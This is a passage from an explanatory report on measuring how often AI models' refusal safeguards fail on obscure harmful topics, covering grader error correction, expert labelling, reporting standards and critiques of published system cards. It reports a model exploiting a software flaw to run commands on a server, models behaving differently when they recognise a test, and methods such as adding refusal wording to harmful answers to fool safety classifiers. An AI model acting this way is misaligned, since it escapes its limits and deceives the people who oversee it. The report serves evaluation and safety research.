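Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For group A, this is (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, which returns the true 0.5%.

When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. Assuming a specificity of 99.5% instead of 99% would raise the corrected rate to 1.06%, and assuming 98.5% would put it just below zero. Assuming a sensitivity of 80%, ten points too low, would only raise it to 0.56%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a model that judged whether two peer reviews made the same criticism, with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity. With those values, the formula cuts a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged.

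Missed failures are the greater danger on obscure topics. The true failure rate in group C is 20%, but if the grader's sensitivity drops to 50% on those topics, it flags only 10.8% of answers. An evaluator who hasn't noticed the drop and corrects the rate using the usual 90% sensitivity gets 11.0%, little more than half the true rate. For the four weak topics, the corrected rate would be 44% instead of 80%.

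The formula does not help when the grader flags nothing, because it then returns zero or less at any sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a flagged rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without human labels. For example, 59 unflagged answers would normally put the failure rate below 5%, but if the grader catches only one failure in five, the same result is compatible with a rate of 25%.

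### Why graders may do worse on obscure subjects

Graders' reliability varies with the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models grade the same answers in six languages. The graders were more consistent on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The percentage of matching verdicts could hide this inconsistency. One grader judged nearly all advice in regulated fields safe, so its verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

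Graders probably make errors on specialist topics partly because, without the relevant knowledge, they cannot tell accurate detail from useless detail. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers that models had written to look harmful while being deliberately wrong. Five grading methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful harmful answers. Letting a simple grader search the web lowered its rate only from 57.8% to 57.1%. The researchers' own method, which checks each step against web sources, still accepted 42%. The researchers did not verify that every answer was wrong, so some of these verdicts may be right. Checking against sources may also be less useful for obscure topics, which may have few reliable ones.

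Accuracy can be hard for people to judge too. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), two medically trained annotators agreed on the accuracy of the evidence in only 60% of 88 conversations. The automatic grader agreed with each of them slightly more often (65% and 62.5%). Even so, it gave 69% of the conversations the top overall rating, compared with 48% in the human ratings after disagreements were settled.

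Some graders rate answers as harmful even when they have no content. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested replies that promised a guide and then stopped. One grader had explicit instructions to treat such replies as harmless, yet gave them an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1.

A grader that takes refusal wording as proof of safety can miss harmful answers, which reduces its sensitivity. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset used to train safety classifiers and found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled harmless. A classifier trained on it could learn to look for the refusal and ignore the rest of the answer. Adding refusal wording to harmful answers made the worst of nine classifiers change its verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of them, compared with only 0.7% for unrelated wording. Two classifiers trained on more varied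 safe answers were much less affected, at about 5%.

Apologies can have a similar effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an earlier study, *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), in which adding an apology shifted graders' preferences between answers by up to 98%. This problem could well be worse on obscure topics, because a grader that cannot assess an answer's technical content has little except its tone to judge.

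Using several graders may not help if they make the same mistakes. On some subjects in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four graders were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found that large models' harm ratings matched one another but not those of students or experts.

None of these experiments directly compared familiar hazards with obscure ones. They give reasons to expect a drop in sensitivity or specificity, but the evaluator has to measure its size.

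### Calibrating each stratum with expert labels

To measure grading error, experts label some of the answers in each stratum, preferably without seeing the grader's verdicts. The evaluator then corrects each stratum's results using the labels from that stratum. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour the Rogan-Gladen estimator because it stays unbiased when the labelled set differs from the test set. But this requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets. Labels from familiar topics would not meet that condition in group C.

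The choice of answers to label matters as much as their number. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 answers, all of which an automatic grader had flagged. People judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Labelling only flagged answers shows how many were false alarms, but not how many harmful answers the grader missed. A random sample contains few failures when failures are rare. In group A, 100 random answers would contain half a failure on average.

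It is usually better for experts to label most or all of the flagged answers and a random sample of the others, as in two-phase screening of prompts. The evaluator then doesn't have to assume that the grader is equally good on every topic. Suppose the evaluator sends 59 prompts on each of the 20 obscure topics, and the grader has 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The grader flags about 127 of the 1,180 answers, and experts find that 118 of these are real failures. They also label a random 100 of the 1,053 unflagged answers and find 11 failures, which implies about 116 failures among all the unflagged answers. The estimated total is 234, or 19.8%, close to the true rate of 20%.

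The interval gets wider, however. Estimating the missed failures from 100 labels raises the standard error for group C to 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 under perfect grading. Those labels also cover only about five unflagged answers per topic, which is too few to show that any single topic's failure rate is below 5%. To show that, an expert would have to read all 59 answers on the topic.

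For the Rogan-Gladen estimator, Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers graded automatically, m₁ is the number of answers experts have labelled as real failures, and m₀ is the number they have labelled as not failures. The denominator increases the variance more when the grader is less accurate. It multiplies the variance by about 1.3 for the grader in group A and by 4.2 if sensitivity falls to 50%.

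The formula also gives the best ratio of labels. In group A, it is about 66 non-failures to each failure. On a weak topic where the grader has 50% sensitivity, it is about 20 failures to each non-failure. Since these ratios depend on unknown rates, Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten labelled answers of each kind.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average error without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a random sample of answers, and the evaluator calculates:

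estimate = grader's rate on the unlabelled answers + (experts' rate − grader's rate) on the labelled ones

Suppose the grader flags 10.8% of the unlabelled answers in group C. Experts label a random sample of 100 answers from the same group and find 20 failures, while the grader flags 11. The grader's rate in the sample is 9 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 10.8% + 9%, or 19.8%. Because the sample is random, this correction is right on average whatever causes the grader's errors.

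A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets. It starts from the experts' rate and adds λ times the difference between the grader's rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method that uses the same random labels. They also prove that ordinary prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. In one test, they estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, with a random 10% of comparisons labelled. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The graders in that test were poor, which hurts Rogan-Gladen most.

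The results are different when failures are rare. The table gives approximate standard errors for group A, with 1,800 answers, 550 human labels and the original grader (90% sensitivity and 99% specificity).

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, random labels | 0.62 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random labels | 0.55 |
| Random human labels alone, ignoring the grader | 0.30 |
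| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.27 |
| Labels for all 26 flagged answers and a random 524 others | 0.19 |
| Perfect grading of all 1,800 answers | 0.17 |

Using the grader with either of the first two methods is worse than ignoring it, because its false alarms vary more from sample to sample than the failures do. Labelling every flagged answer removes the false alarms, but the other 524 labelled answers would include no missed failures about three-quarters of the time. The evaluator would therefore still need an upper bound that works for a sample with no failures.

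Arawjo's rule of thumb uses the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and human ones. A grader is worth using if this is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The grader scores only 0.28 in group A, despite being right 99% of the time. It scores 0.40 in group C, even though its sensitivity falls to 50%, because failures are more common there. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

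### The constrained likelihood method

When expert labels are scarce, estimates of the grader's error rates can be far off. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) proposed limiting these estimates to a plausible range. Their method finds the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that makes all the verdicts, human and automatic, most probable, while keeping the grader's error rates within 75% credible intervals calculated from the expert labels. For example, if the grader flagged five of ten known failures, its estimated sensitivity would have to fall between about 34% and 66%.

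The limits make the estimate less variable but can bias it if the true value lies outside them. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the alternatives. A version with separate limits for each stratum cut the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels. Those strata grouped answers by the grader's confidence, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with topics as strata.

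Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, an error in the limit on the false-alarm rate matters far more than an equal error in the limit on sensitivity. At a failure rate of 0.5%, it matters 199 times as much. On a topic with an 80% failure rate, an error in the sensitivity limit matters four times as much as an equal error in the false-alarm limit.

### Willing but wrong answers

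A model may agree to a harmful request but give instructions that would not work. An evaluator could count every answer except a refusal as a failure, or only answers that are correct and complete enough to use. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) argued that counting made-up instructions as harmful produces false positives. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) puts incorrect answers in a separate category.

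The choice can change the results greatly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, then used existing attacks to get past the refusals. The models' accuracy on mathematics fell by up to 92%. Wu and colleagues checked answers that four benchmarks had counted as successful attacks. Their method rejected 22% to 51% of the answers from three benchmarks and none from the fourth. Nobody has established which verdicts are right where their method and the original labels disagree.

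Counting every answer as real help, whether or not it is correct, probably overstates the rate of help most on obscure topics, where models tend to know less. Suppose a model answers half the requests on each of two topics, and 90% of its answers are correct on the familiar topic but only 20% on the obscure one. The rates of real help are then 45% and 10%, but counting every answer would give 50% for both.

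The rate of real help better indicates the harm this model could do now. Willingness shows whether the safeguard works, and a more knowledgeable successor with the same weakness could raise the rate of real help on the obscure topic from 10% to 45%. For some subjects, including chemical and biological weapons, Wu and colleagues say that a model should refuse regardless of accuracy, so any answer other than a refusal can count as a failure.

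The expert labels must use the same definition as the rate being estimated. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled willing but wrong answers as harmful. An evaluator who used such labels to correct a rate of real help would overestimate it. One solution is to record willingness and real help separately. A non-specialist can usually judge whether the model tried to help, which leaves the expert to check the willing answers for accuracy. The expert should also read a random sample of apparent refusals, because some may contain real help.

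## Reporting a topic-level evaluation and judging one

Most people who rely on a safeguard evaluation never see the prompts, the answers or the expert labels, so they can judge its failure rates only if the evaluator publishes the design along with the results. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures for leading models and found only one result that included the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures gave the information about clustering needed to interpret the rate.

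### What to publish

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which the evaluator fills in once for each harm category. The fields include what counts as one trial, the number of answers per prompt, an exact upper bound and the strongest claim that the test supports. For example, if AdvBench's 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs in a test for a very rare hazard, the evaluator would claim a failure rate of at most one in 174 instead of just reporting that none appeared. If the hazard may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, the evaluator has to say so and name the other evidence they rely on.

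The template takes the categories as given and has no field for how the evaluator compiled the topic list, which topics went untested, how likely each prompt was to be selected or how often the grader is wrong. With only one entry per category, readers can also miss a weak topic within a category. Filling in all 22 fields for each of 100 topics would take 2,200 entries, and some would be guesses. For example, the intra-cluster correlation can't be estimated from a topic with no failures, so the evaluator has to use an estimate from similar topics.

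NIST's draft guide *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2, January 2026) covers the whole evaluation process, from setting objectives and choosing a benchmark to analysing the results and qualifying the claims. But it addresses benchmarks in general, which come with their questions already chosen, and choosing the questions is most of the difficulty when the topics are obscure.

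A short reporting standard for obscure topics can keep Kaur's counts and bounds and add the missing fields. The last column shows invented entries for one weak topic.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Requests, products, languages and period covered | English requests to the public chatbot in its first year |
| Topic list | Sources, date, and the rule for separating topics | 100 topics from two specialist lists, merged on 1 March |
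| Selection | Prompts drawn and prompts available, with the topic's share | 59 drawn at random from 200; share 0.05% |
| Results | Prompts and refusal failures for every topic | 47 failures in 59 prompts |
| Clustering | Prompt families, writers and answers per prompt | No paraphrases, 59 writers, one answer each |
| Grading | Definition of failure, and the grader's measured errors | An expert read all 59 answers |
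| Upper bound | Method, confidence level, and whether it is separate or joint | 88%; one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson, this topic alone |
| Untested topics | Number, reason and estimated share of requests | Three listed topics had no realistic prompts; unlisted topics make up about 5% of requests |

Kaur also wants evaluators to register the categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria publicly before anyone decides whether to release the model. Otherwise an evaluator who saw weak results on one topic could merge it with similar topics, and the published table would still look complete.

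### A published case

A system card is a developer's report on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. Section 4 reports how the model handled harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The score is the harmless response rate, the share of prompts whose answers did not facilitate the harm.

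| Model | API, without a system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 99.53% (± 0.08%) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 98.54% (± 0.14%) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 99.54% (± 0.07%) |

Through the API, the interface that programmers use, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of prompts and Opus 5 on 3.66% when neither had a system prompt (a set of standing instructions). The gap of 1.67 percentage points is more than twice its margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On Anthropic's own site, Claude.ai, which supplies a system prompt, Fable 5.1's failure rate fell to 0.47%, lower than Opus 5's. The first column is therefore more relevant to a company that builds a product on the API without adding its own instructions.

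Anthropic attributes most of the API gap to one area, illegal substances, but gives no score for it. A reader can still work out roughly how large the change must have been. If all 16 areas count equally, which Anthropic does not specify, an area that accounts for more than half of the gap must have dropped by more than:

0.5 × 1.67 × 16 = 13.4 percentage points

Child safety (99.90%), suicide and self-harm (99.30%), and disordered eating (95.69%) also have their own scores. On the same assumption, the remaining 13 areas have an average failure rate of about 6.2%. The rate for illegal substances must be more than 13.4%, so the other 12 areas average at most about 5.6%. Those 12 could all be close to their average, or a few could be much worse. An obscure topic is even harder to find, because it would be a small part of one of those areas.

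Anthropic discloses two features of the test that raise the failure rate. It left out safeguards that protect the model in public use, such as real-time probes, so the result measures the model's own refusals. It also chose to grade conservatively. In the illegal substances area, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but the grader flagged them anyway. The rate of real help is therefore probably below 5.33%, but people outside Anthropic would need expert labels for a sample of the flagged answers to estimate how far below.

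The card also omits the number of prompts, overall and for each area. If its margins of error are ordinary 95% margins, Fable 5's score on the API has the precision of about 26,000 independent answers, and Fable 5.1's has the precision of about 3,600. Anthropic may have used fewer prompts for the newer model or allowed for clustering, but the card doesn't explain the difference. Spread evenly over 16 areas and seven languages, 3,600 answers would be about 32 per combination. It is also unclear whether the same prompts were translated into all seven languages, in which case each prompt and its translations would form a family.

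### Perfect scores and small suites

Section 4 contains several scores of 100% with no interval. One is for Opus 5 on Claude.ai, where it had no failures on 300 harmful prompts about elections. If those prompts are a random and independent sample of such prompts, the zero-failure bound implies that the failure rate could still be as high as 1.0%. On the API, the score was 99.67% (± 0.66%), which corresponds to one failure. That interval extends above 100% because it uses the normal approximation, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 1.6%. Opus 5 also scored 100% on child safety, but readers can't calculate a bound because they don't know the number of prompts.

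Anthropic's new test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) has sixteen scenarios. Policy experts specify a simulated user's goals and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user in ten conversations per scenario. If outcomes within a scenario had an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5, the 160 conversations would provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. A scenario with no failures in ten conversations could still have a failure rate of 26%. Even if none of the 160 conversations failed, and the scenarios were a random sample of influence operations, up to 17% of other scenarios might produce a failure within ten conversations.

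The published results combine all sixteen scenarios, so they do not show whether failures were concentrated in a few. Readers also cannot use the multi-turn scores to find the weakest policy area, because each area has its own grading rubric and Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas.

The card's tests of coding agents have the opposite gap, with counts but no intervals. The model received 61 malicious requests ten times each and refused 90.3% of the time, so it failed to refuse in 59 of 610 runs. Those failures could come from six requests that it almost never refused or from 59 requests that it failed to refuse once each. A list of failures per request would show which, and Anthropic must already have the data.

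### Later Anthropic cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again reports a single-turn score slightly below that of Opus 5, mainly because of illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Because the problem with illegal substances recurred, it is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But if both tests used similar prompts and the same strict grading, they would share any bias, so the second result would not confirm the first fully independently.

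Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the models' card, cheema (2026) focuses on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's analysis linked such recognition to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The audit was separate from the tests of harmful requests, but the same question applies to them. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low on every topic.

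### Signs of a poor evaluation

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| No defined target population | A claim about "harmful requests" with no product, language or period |
| Categories too broad | One score for a whole policy area, or a named problem with no figure |
| Missing counts | Percentages without numbers of prompts, especially 100% |
| Inflated sample size | Paraphrases, repeated answers or red-team messages counted as separate trials |
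| Unsuitable intervals | Ranges of zero width, or ranges that extend past 0% or 100% |
| Unchecked grading | No expert labels on specialist topics, or labels only for flagged answers |
| Selective testing | No mention of topics that lacked prompts or that the evaluator dropped |
| Unequal comparisons | Models tested with different prompts, graders or numbers of attempts |

A poor score is not on the list because a developer that reports a decline and names the area responsible, as Anthropic did twice, gives readers more useful information than one that publishes only a high average.

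Large counts of red-team messages are easy to misread. Anthropic reports that one outside company spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. Kaur would count each adaptive campaign as one trial, which makes far fewer than 6,500 trials. Anthropic does not calculate a failure rate from this testing. A second company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and obtained useful information on none of them. If the queries are independent, the attacker's success rate on queries of the same kind has an upper bound of about 3%.

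### Publishing results without advertising the weak topics

Full topic-level results would show malicious users which topics are weak. In the example programme, someone who tried the 100 topics at random would need an average of about 31 prompts to get help on a weak one, but 1.25 if they knew which four were weak.

Publishing which topics are weak gives limited help to a person with a fixed aim, who can find out whether the safeguard holds on their topic by asking the model. The more serious risk may be drawing attention to a hazard that few people would have thought of, and suggesting that the model will help with it. But if the developer keeps the weak topics secret, customers can't add their own protections on them, and outsiders can't check whether the developer has fixed them.

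One compromise is to publish every topic's counts under a code number. Readers could then see that topic 17 had 47 failures in 59 prompts, recalculate the bounds and count the topics above a tolerance. Readers may still be able to identify a topic if the table also gives a narrow subject area or an unusual share of requests, so the evaluator should publish those details only for larger groups of topics. The evaluator can usually name broad areas, since a misuser would learn almost nothing from "illegal substances". The evaluator can release the remaining names once the developer has fixed the weakness and tests on a fresh sample have confirmed the fix, unless the name itself is hazardous.

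Developers already withhold some safety findings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases such as Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. It omits the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing vulnerabilities. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The organisations with the weaknesses were separate from the company reporting them. When a safeguard is weak on some topic, the developer both has the weakness and reports it, so an outside body has to hold the full results if anyone else is to check them.

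METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, using access to the model and non-public information from Anthropic. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment did not cover refusals, so it is only a partial precedent, but a similar arrangement could work for obscure topics. The outside body would receive the named topics and their results, retest some that it chose, and publish how many were weak and how many the developer had since fixed.

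The developer could reasonably ask the body to remove a topic's name, but not to change a count or a conclusion. The body should disclose how many removals it accepted. Kaur argues that independent evaluators should check a test's results and also judge whether its design can support its claims. To judge the design, the body would need the complete topic list, including untested topics. It would also have to guard the list closely, because a leak would give misusers the topic names and failure rates together.
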